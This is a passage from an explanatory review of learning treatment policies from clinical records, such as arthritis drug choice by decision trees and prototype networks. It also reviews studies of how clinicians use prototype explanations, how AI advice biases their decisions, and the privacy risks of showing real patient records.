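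The researchers worry most about unmeasured confounders in the version that uses outcomes, because it looks for the treatment whose patients did best, and those patients may have been healthier to begin with. Testing on held-out patients does not remove this bias, since the same unrecorded factors affect them too. This version's arthritis score of 3.2 also has an effective sample of only 17 patients.

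In another analysis, the researchers raised the probability of switching drugs by up to 50 percentage points in every group. Estimated disease activity fell under most versions of this policy, although the estimates became much less certain. The same records therefore seem to support both keeping settled patients on their drugs and changing drugs more often than doctors do now. Both could be right for different patients, but a bias that makes almost any departure from current practice look good would produce the same results.

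Other groups cannot easily check the arthritis estimates. The code for *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* is public, but according to its repository, the registry data are available only through a commercial subscription.

### Should common practice become the standard?

The case for standardising rests on the experience of many clinicians. Suppose two drugs suit a group of patients, but one is better, and each of 101 clinicians independently has a 60% chance of choosing it. About 60% of patients would get the better drug, but a policy that followed the majority would choose it about 98% of the time. Matsson adds that variation in arthritis care is a well-documented problem, and that standardising the most frequent treatments could improve quality and cut costs. Another argument is that doctors can read the policy and researchers can evaluate it, whereas an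 apparently better policy may be impossible to test.

The calculation works only if clinicians choose better than chance and make their mistakes independently. If each clinician had a 40% chance of choosing the better drug, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time, and standardising on its choice would make care worse. A mistaken belief that most doctors learned from the same textbook has the same effect. Matsson and colleagues likewise note that the most common patterns in their registry are not necessarily the best practice.

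The British arthritis data show that following the majority can still correct mistakes. Among treated patients with lung disease, 46% received methotrexate alone, 11% received it in combination, and 43% received other drugs. A policy of recommending the most common treatment would mean giving these patients methotrexate alone, in line with the newer evidence. Methotrexate alone was also the most common choice among White, Asian and Black patients, but 58% of White patients received it, compared with 45% of Asian and 44% of Black patients. Following the majority would have removed this disparity.

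Following the most common practice avoids a mistake only when fewer than half of doctors make it. *Guideline Concordance and Documentation of Allopurinol Initiation Across Clinical Specialties*, a study of a gout drug, found that none of the 31 cardiology prescriptions with a documented reason followed the guidelines. A policy that learned from these prescriptions would have repeated the error for every patient. In primary care, the odds of prescribing against the guidelines were 71 times those in rheumatology after adjustment for age and sex, though the confidence interval is very wide (27 to 211).

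Developers can compare a policy with guidelines before anyone uses it, and that check would have caught the allopurinol error. The check helps least when doctors most need advice. Arthritis guidelines are firm about starting with methotrexate but leave the choice open after the first biologic fails, when the registry also shows more treatment patterns. A doctor might reasonably want to know what colleagues usually do then, but no independent standard shows whether they are right.

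Some variation is also justified. A patient who cannot manage injections may do better on tablets even if most similar patients receive injections. Keeping two or three options in the policy leaves room for such preferences, but only if clinicians treat the options as a shortlist. If followed literally, the policy with k = 2 would assign the drugs at random, with probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5% in the earlier example, regardless of what the patient wants. It would also override good decisions that clinicians based on unrecorded facts, as in the hidden-factor world.

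*Common practice also goes out of date.* In the arthritis registry, the share of patients starting on a JAK inhibitor rose to almost 20% in 2018 to 2021. *Changes in the use patterns of bDMARDs in patients with rheumatic diseases*, a study of 4,543 people in Spain who started a first biologic between 2007 and 2020, found that TNF inhibitors became less common as a first choice. A policy that gives equal weight to ten years of records would lag behind such changes. Using only the latest years would not always help. A policy trained on records from 2018 to 2021 would have reflected doctors' growing use of JAK inhibitors just before the 2022 European guidelines addressed the drugs' heart and cancer risks. Refitting the policy every year and checking it against current safety warnings would reduce the problem, but the sample would be smaller, and the policy still could not recommend a drug too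 new to appear in the records.

Trends in the records can also mislead. Matsson and colleagues found that patients stayed on their first therapy for a median of 153 days in 2018 to 2021, down from 208 days in 2015 to 2017. They explain in the preprint that the calculation includes only patients who had already moved to another therapy. It leaves out someone who started a drug in 2021 and was still taking it at the end of the year, but includes someone who switched after two months. Part of the fall may therefore come from the shorter follow-up of recent patients.

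The majority rule does little to protect small groups. The researchers required each leaf of a tree to contain at least 1% to 5% of the training records. Of the 1,565 arthritis patients in the study, 1,041 had a recorded answer about pregnancy, and three of those were pregnant at the start. No leaf could represent these three separately, so the policy would give them the most common treatment for patients who resembled them in other ways. For some, that would be a combination that often includes methotrexate, which can cause miscarriage and birth defects. Rheumatologists know this, but the leaf's description would not mention pregnancy, so someone reading the tree would not see the danger. A safe system needs fixed rules for such cases alongside the learned policy.

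The model's inputs include insurance type (private, Medicare, Medicaid or none), and 72% of patients had private insurance. Insurance can affect which drugs patients can afford, so a tree that used it would predict treatment more accurately. If used for advice, though, the tree could recommend a cheaper drug to a poorer patient because similar patients had received it. Removing insurance does not fully solve this, since other variables such as age are related to it. Removing it may bias off-policy evaluation if insurance also affects outcomes. Developers may therefore need one model to estimate the weights and another to give advice.

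Finally, standardising treatment removes variation that researchers could learn from. When OHDSI, the network behind the 2016 study of treatment pathways, announced its results, the Stanford researcher Nigam Shah argued that wide variation in second-line diabetes drugs could help identify the more effective ones. Matsson and colleagues also see the variation in their registry as an opportunity to test new guidelines. If every clinic adopted the most common treatment, records would soon contain few patients on anything else, and it would be hard to tell from them whether another treatment worked better.

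A clinic could standardise treatment and still learn which drug works better by using the two-option policy's probabilities to assign consenting patients at random to the two most common drugs. This would be a randomised trial, so unrecorded frailty would differ between the two groups only by chance, which reweighting old records cannot guarantee. Random assignment would make sense only where both drugs are acceptable and doctors do not know which is better. Where good evidence favours one drug, as with methotrexate as the first treatment for arthritis, there is little reason to preserve the variation.

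### Decision trees or prototypes

Matsson chose decision trees for this method because they divide patients into separate groups, called leaves, and everyone in a leaf has the same estimated probability of each treatment. A classic result in statistics shows that comparing patients with equal treatment probabilities is enough to adjust for the confounders in the records. Researchers can therefore compare treatments within a leaf, as long as the tree's probabilities are accurate. Logistic regression can be just as easy to read, but it does not produce groups.

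Prototypes also produce groups, but the boundaries between them are less clear. A developer could assign each patient to the nearest prototype and recommend the most common treatment in that group. The advice would fit on a page with ten patient records. But two members of the same group can have very different treatment probabilities, and no simple rule separates one group from the next. A rheumatologist can challenge a tree's advice by disputing a particular cut-off for disease activity, while prototype groups have no such cut-offs.

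The alternative is to recommend the treatment to which the network assigns the highest probability for each patient. This avoids the hard boundaries, but the advice may not match the usual treatment of the prototype patients shown. Suppose prototype A has weights of 3 for a JAK inhibitor, 2 for a TNF inhibitor and 0 for another biologic, and prototype B has weights of 0, 2 and 3. A patient with a similarity of 0.6 to both gets totals of 1.8, 2.4 and 1.8. The recommendation would be the TNF inhibitor, although patients at prototype A mostly get the JAK inhibitor and patients at prototype B mostly get the other biologic.

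Prototypes are more promising for sepsis than for arthritis, because they predicted treatment better than a decision tree only for sepsis. But the most common sepsis dose had an effective sample of only 64 patients. A more accurate model would probably not change that sample size much, because it would not make doctors agree more often.

Clinics can also use the two methods together. The tree would supply the groups and the advice, and each leaf would come with two real patients, one who received the most common treatment and one who did not. A rheumatologist could compare their records to look for a reason for the difference that the tree missed. If the patient who received something else had a recent infection or was planning a pregnancy, the leaf needs an exception before anyone uses it for advice.

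## Studies with clinicians and other users

Showing clinicians real patients, including two records beside a decision tree's recommendation, relies on their being able to draw sound conclusions from those records. Researchers have tested how well people understand explanations by example, but mostly with images, such as bird photographs, rather than treatment records.

### Similar to the network, similar to a person

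An explanation by example works only if a person sees roughly the same resemblance as the model. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* on ProtoPNet, a widely used network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. The network had learned to recognise 200 bird species. They took photos it had classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see. In one example, the network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photo, with a higher similarity score than the real head had received. It still named the right species, so users couldn't tell from the prediction that anything had gone wrong.

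In a second experiment, the researchers heavily compressed the training photos of 100 species and left the rest unchanged. People can barely see the difference. But when the network received an uncompressed photo of one of those 100 species, the photo's similarity to the closest prototype dropped sharply. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, but the prototypes did not show this.

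Carefully designed noise is unlikely to get into a blood test by accident, but differences in how hospitals record data can mislead a model much as compression can. Suppose one hospital measures blood pressure every hour and another every four hours, and the first also starts vasopressors earlier. An encoder could learn to match patients by how often their blood pressure was measured. A doctor comparing the charts would see two patients with low blood pressure and take that as the reason for the match. Developers can check for this by keeping only one of every four hourly readings and recalculating the similarity.

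Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 experiments on four kinds of visual explanation, with 50 online participants in each. They mostly used photos of birds, because people who cannot tell the species apart have to rely on the explanation. In one test, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet's prototypes, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. If a model were right 85% of the time and users accepted its predictions at these rates, about 89% of the accepted predictions would be right, but users would reject more than a quarter of the correct ones.

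Another test showed four predictions for the same photo and asked which was correct. Participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants' own similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

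*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people give inconsistently, and hides the network's similarity scores. The objection to ratings weakens the correlation of 0.06 more than the result on choosing among four predictions. Clinicians could compare pairs instead of giving fine-grained ratings. A rheumatologist would read a new patient's history and two prototypes, then choose the prototype more like the patient. If the rheumatologist and the model agreed on 90 of 100 such pairs, the model's measure of similarity would be close to the rheumatologist's own judgment. The rheumatologist would learn almost nothing from the model's match if they agreed on only 55.

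Rheumatologists know far more about arthritis than the online participants knew about birds, so they may do better. But expertise also affects which prototypes people like. In *ProtoSSL*, final-year medical students preferred one model's prototype heart tracings to another's, although the preferred model predicted slightly less well. In one example, the preferred prototype showed the typical sign of the diagnosis more distinctly. *ProtoSSL* suggests that students favour clear examples. For treatment, a clear example could be a poor choice, because many patients have several conditions and a complicated drug history.

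### Prototypes that do not explain the prediction

Even if people agree with a model's similarity judgments, the displayed prototypes may have little to do with why the model works. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes in a bird classifier with parts of car photos. In one case, the most important match was between a bird's eye and a car's headlight. The best of three versions still classified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before. The smallest version's accuracy fell more, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

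High accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes are meaningful, because the encoder and output weights can make good predictions from reference points that make no sense to people. Using images of skin lesions and bones, Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who tampers with a prototype network can make its explanations hide the real reason for a prediction. Plausible prototypes are therefore not proof that a model is safe for a hospital to use.

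Treatment models may be less vulnerable to this problem because they have fewer prototypes. The bird classifier had 2,000, while the sepsis model had ten and used two for each prediction. Developers could test this by replacing the sepsis model's ten prototype histories with those of patients who have a different disease, refitting the output weights and measuring how much accuracy falls. If it hardly fell, the model's accuracy would not depend much on the original ten.

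Such tests are rare. *Deep Prototype Learning* examined 26 medical imaging models that explain themselves with cases or parts of cases, and only four of the studies tested whether the explanations were faithful, meaning that they show what the model really uses. The survey proposes five questions for evaluating a model, which developers could adapt to treatment records:

| Question | Possible test on treatment records |
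|---|---|
| Do the prototypes affect the prediction at all? | Switch off all the similarities and recalculate |
| Does the match depend on what the display highlights? | Delete the highlighted entries and recalculate the similarity |
| Does this prototype affect the prediction? | Remove it and recalculate the probabilities |
| Is the prototype clinically meaningful? | Ask clinicians to describe and rate it |
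| Does it help clinicians decide? | Compare their decisions with and without it |

None of the 26 studies covered all five tests. Matsson and Johansson's treatment model passes the first by design, because it predicts from similarities alone. Yu and colleagues' network, which reweights the patient's own encoding, would need that test. The third is easy for a model that uses only two prototypes per prediction. The second, fourth and fifth are hard for treatment records, and the last two of these need clinicians.

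Choukali, Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, asked pathologists to score how much medically relevant information each prototype contained. When ProtoPNet was trained to separate harmless from malignant breast tumours, it often relied on irrelevant parts of the image. The researchers divided each class into clusters and trained the network to recognise the clusters instead. Accuracy improved by 8% and the pathologists' relevance score by 18%. In an experiment with birds, the network relied on irrelevant features most when it had few classes to tell apart.

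That could be a warning for treatment models, many of which have only two options, such as giving a drug or withholding it. Splitting the patients on each drug into several types before training might help for the same reason. It might also produce prototypes that a clinician can recognise, because people on the same drug often take it for different reasons.

### Ten clinicians and 65 ultrasound scans

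In a reader study, clinicians judge the same kind of case with and without help. *Deep Prototype Learning* found only one in which they worked with prototype explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, recruited nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training. Each participant estimated how far along the pregnancy was from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They normally take measurements to do this, so nobody was an expert at judging it by eye.

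The participants worked through three stages, at least a day apart. In the first they had no help, in the second they saw the model's estimate, and in the third they also saw the prototypes behind it. The model was a version of ProtoPNet with 65 prototypes. It showed four per image, which on average covered about 80% of its reasoning.

| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the estimate and prototypes |
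|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Answers within the model's estimated range | 35% | 70% | 73% |

The model's estimate helped a great deal, but the prototypes may have added nothing, since the further improvement of 1.4 days was not statistically significant. Four of the ten participants did worse with the prototypes than without them. Individual changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse, and together they are consistent with an average effect between 4.5 days better and 1.7 days worse. If the true benefit were 1.4 days and clinicians varied as much as these ten did, a study would need about 80 of them to have a good chance of detecting it.

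Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the model, using the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first says 30 weeks, the model says 20 and the sonographer then says 23.5, the weight is 0.65. This was the average when participants saw only the model's estimate. With the prototypes it was 0.71, again not a significant change. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying it. In the final stage, they ignored the model when it was closer to the truth about twice as often as they followed it when it was further away.

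Trust did not rise significantly either. If anything, the participants' answers suggested more distrust. After the study, they were less comfortable with using such a model in their own work, and their average rating fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Their confidence rose slightly, but they all saw the three stages in the same order, so the increase could come from practice.

Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, but they could say so only afterwards. Nothing known beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Some participants' opinions were also a poor guide to whether the explanations had helped them. The participant whose error rose most wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer. Another, whose error hardly changed, found the explanations very confusing because the highlighted areas often had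 no relation to the scan.

A patient history might suit clinicians better than a highlighted patch of an image, since they read histories every day. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format took extra mental effort. If that is why prototypes helped so little, rheumatologists reading a drug history might benefit more, but the ultrasound results cannot show whether they would.

The survey covered only images, so it would have missed studies of other medical data. One example is *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a study of an interpretable model intended to help clinicians classify brain-wave patterns related to seizures and brain injury.

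### When the advice is wrong

Explanations are most valuable when the model makes a mistake, because they could help the clinician notice it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, describes an experiment on AI advice in general, which it calls the clearest experimental estimate of bias toward following such advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

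| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The deliberately credible start may have made the effect larger than it would be in practice. The effect was milder in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, in which 223 dermatologists made 24 classifications each, first alone and then with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was wrong. At those rates, advice has to be right more than 70% of the time to help on average. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted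 decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also found that wrong advice often made diagnoses worse, and that experts were less likely to follow it.

Explanations do not reliably prevent this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another scoping review, describes a study in which clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. It also reports that some explanations led clinicians to rely too much on the AI, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a systematic review which found that explanations can raise trust when clear and clinically relevant, and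 lower it when confusing.

A prototype patient who did well could reassure users even when the model is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly recommends a JAK inhibitor for someone with heart disease and shows a similar patient whose arthritis improved on the drug. The record is real and easy to follow, and the good outcome may distract users from the heart disease. Also showing a similar patient who was treated differently, as suggested earlier for decision trees, might reduce that risk.

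Treatment advice is harder to judge as right or wrong than an estimate of a pregnancy's length, because the records never show how a patient would have done on another drug. Researchers could still include clear errors in an experiment, such as recommending methotrexate during pregnancy, and count how often clinicians miss them.

### One similar patient or a whole cohort

Clinicians can also look at the outcomes of many similar patients. In 2014 Christopher Longhurst, Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah proposed a "green button" in electronic health records that doctors could use when no guideline covered a patient's case, to see what had happened to similar patients. Stanford later ran a consultation service based on this idea, in which specialists answered clinicians' questions by searching past records and writing a report. The company Atropos Health grew out of that work.

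Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, built a smaller, automatic version for a public clinic in Singapore, using the records of 10,059 people with diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats. For a new patient, the program finds the ten most similar people and counts how many developed a complication within five years. If four did, the doctor can tell the patient that four in ten people like them had a complication, and can open all ten records.

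The program compares 69 variables, and three clinicians set the weights for most of them. Their weights raised the AUROC from 0.688 to 0.718. Logistic regression scored 0.695 and a random forest 0.764, so predicting from ten similar patients was less accurate than the best models. An estimate based on ten patients is also imprecise. If four of them had a complication, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Using more patients would narrow that range, but the additional patients would be less similar to the new one.

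Fang and colleagues tried the program in a mock consultation with a 40-year-old whose diabetes was poorly controlled, and describe using it to persuade a patient to start insulin. This shows that a doctor can use the program, but it doesn't show that patients understand it or do better. The records of the ten similar patients are also weak evidence for insulin. Of the 69 variables, 58 describe the drugs a person was taking, so the program mostly selected people on similar drugs. Their complications show how risky the patient's present situation is, but they don't show how much insulin would reduce the risk.

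A doctor who can open individual records and wants the patient to accept insulin could choose the person with the worst complications, and the patient might remember that story better than the six people who had none. Fang and colleagues count it as an advantage that such stories make the prediction more compelling. A fixed rule, such as always opening the most similar patient's record, would prevent the doctor from picking the most frightening one.

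A prototype raises the same question about what a single outcome represents. Suppose a rheumatologist is considering a JAK inhibitor for someone whose disease activity index is 20. The prototype patient started at about the same level and reached 6 after six months. Among 100 similar patients who took the drug, 15 had stopped by then because of side effects. Of the 85 who continued, the middle half had an index between 7 and 18. The prototype patient did better than at least three quarters of those who stayed on the drug, but the rheumatologist could not have known this from that patient's record.

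The cohort would also omit details, such as the prototype patient having paused the drug during an infection and restarted it at a lower dose. A display can show both the prototype and the cohort by marking the prototype's outcome on a chart of the cohort's outcomes. Neither shows whether the JAK inhibitor caused the improvement, and a consultation service can adjust the comparison only for recorded differences.

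### Showing a real person's record

A real patient's record is easier to check than an invented one, but the patient may not want strangers to read it, and removing the name is often not enough to make it anonymous. In the American arthritis registry, almost every sequence of six or more therapies was unique, so an acquaintance who knew which drugs a patient had taken could recognise the record and learn the rest of it. Criticisms are riskier than prototypes because they are chosen for being unusual. A k-medoids prototype is safer because it is central to its group, but its exact dates and test results may still be unique.

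A model can also leak information without displaying a record. Some hospitals train image models together by exchanging learned prototypes, which are lists of numbers, instead of patients' images. The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* warns that these lists still summarise patients and may reveal something about them. It recommends testing this with simulated attacks that try to reconstruct a patient's data or work out whether a particular person was in the training set. It also mentions a possible defence, differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that including or excluding any one person hardly changes the result.

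Differential privacy does not work well with prototypes that are real patient records. Anyone who recognises a displayed record knows for certain that the patient was in the data, and noise added during training cannot change that. A clinic that wants to keep using real records as prototypes has to limit what it shows or who can see it. For example, it could show full records only to staff who already have access to the hospital's files, and publish only each group's treatment rates.

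For a wider audience, the clinic could make each record less exact. It might replace a patient's age with a ten-year band, remove dates and show only the most recent drugs, until at least 20 people in the records match the description. The model should then encode the altered record and use that as the prototype, so that the display still matches what the model uses. Developers would also have to measure accuracy again, since a vaguer record may represent the group less well.

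Bektaş and Gönen accept synthetic patients as prototypes. Synthetic patients protect privacy better than real ones, as long as they are not near copies of them, but readers cannot check them against an actual course of treatment.

With ten prototypes, a simpler solution is to ask the ten patients for permission. This would be impractical for a nearest-neighbour program that might display any of 10,000 people. If a patient refuses, the developer can use the next most similar history and refit the model. The clinic should check whether some groups, such as people with stigmatised conditions, refuse more often, because the prototypes would then misrepresent them. It also needs a way to remove a patient's record if they later withdraw permission.

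### What nobody has tested yet

No published trial appears to have tested prototypes of treatment practice with clinicians. The closest experiment on prototypes that explain a policy used a computer-controlled racing car. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people tried to predict what the car would do in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Prototypes helped people anticipate when the car would fail but did not make them more confident overall. Prototypes selected by an algorithm worked almost as well as ones chosen by hand.

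This is encouraging because it tests whether people understand a whole policy, which a summary of treatment practice should help them do. But the car follows a single policy, whereas a hospital's records mix the decisions of many clinicians. After reading ten prototypes, someone might predict the most common treatment correctly and still believe that all the clinicians agree on it.

A similar experiment with clinicians would be fairly easy to run. Rheumatologists could estimate, for new patients, what share of their colleagues would choose each drug. Researchers could check these estimates against treatment records without needing to know which drug is best. One group would first read ten prototype histories, a second would read the same histories with treatment rates, and a third would read a short decision tree. If the first group's estimates leaned towards the drugs the prototype patients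 had received, that would confirm that a single case misleads readers about common practice.

A test of advice would be harder and would need more people than the ultrasound study. It would have to include clearly unsafe recommendations and compare clinicians who see only the advice with those who also see a prototype or a cohort. It would also need to follow the clinicians for months, because people may learn to use prototypes better with practice, or stop reading them, and Nicolson and colleagues measured only first reactions.
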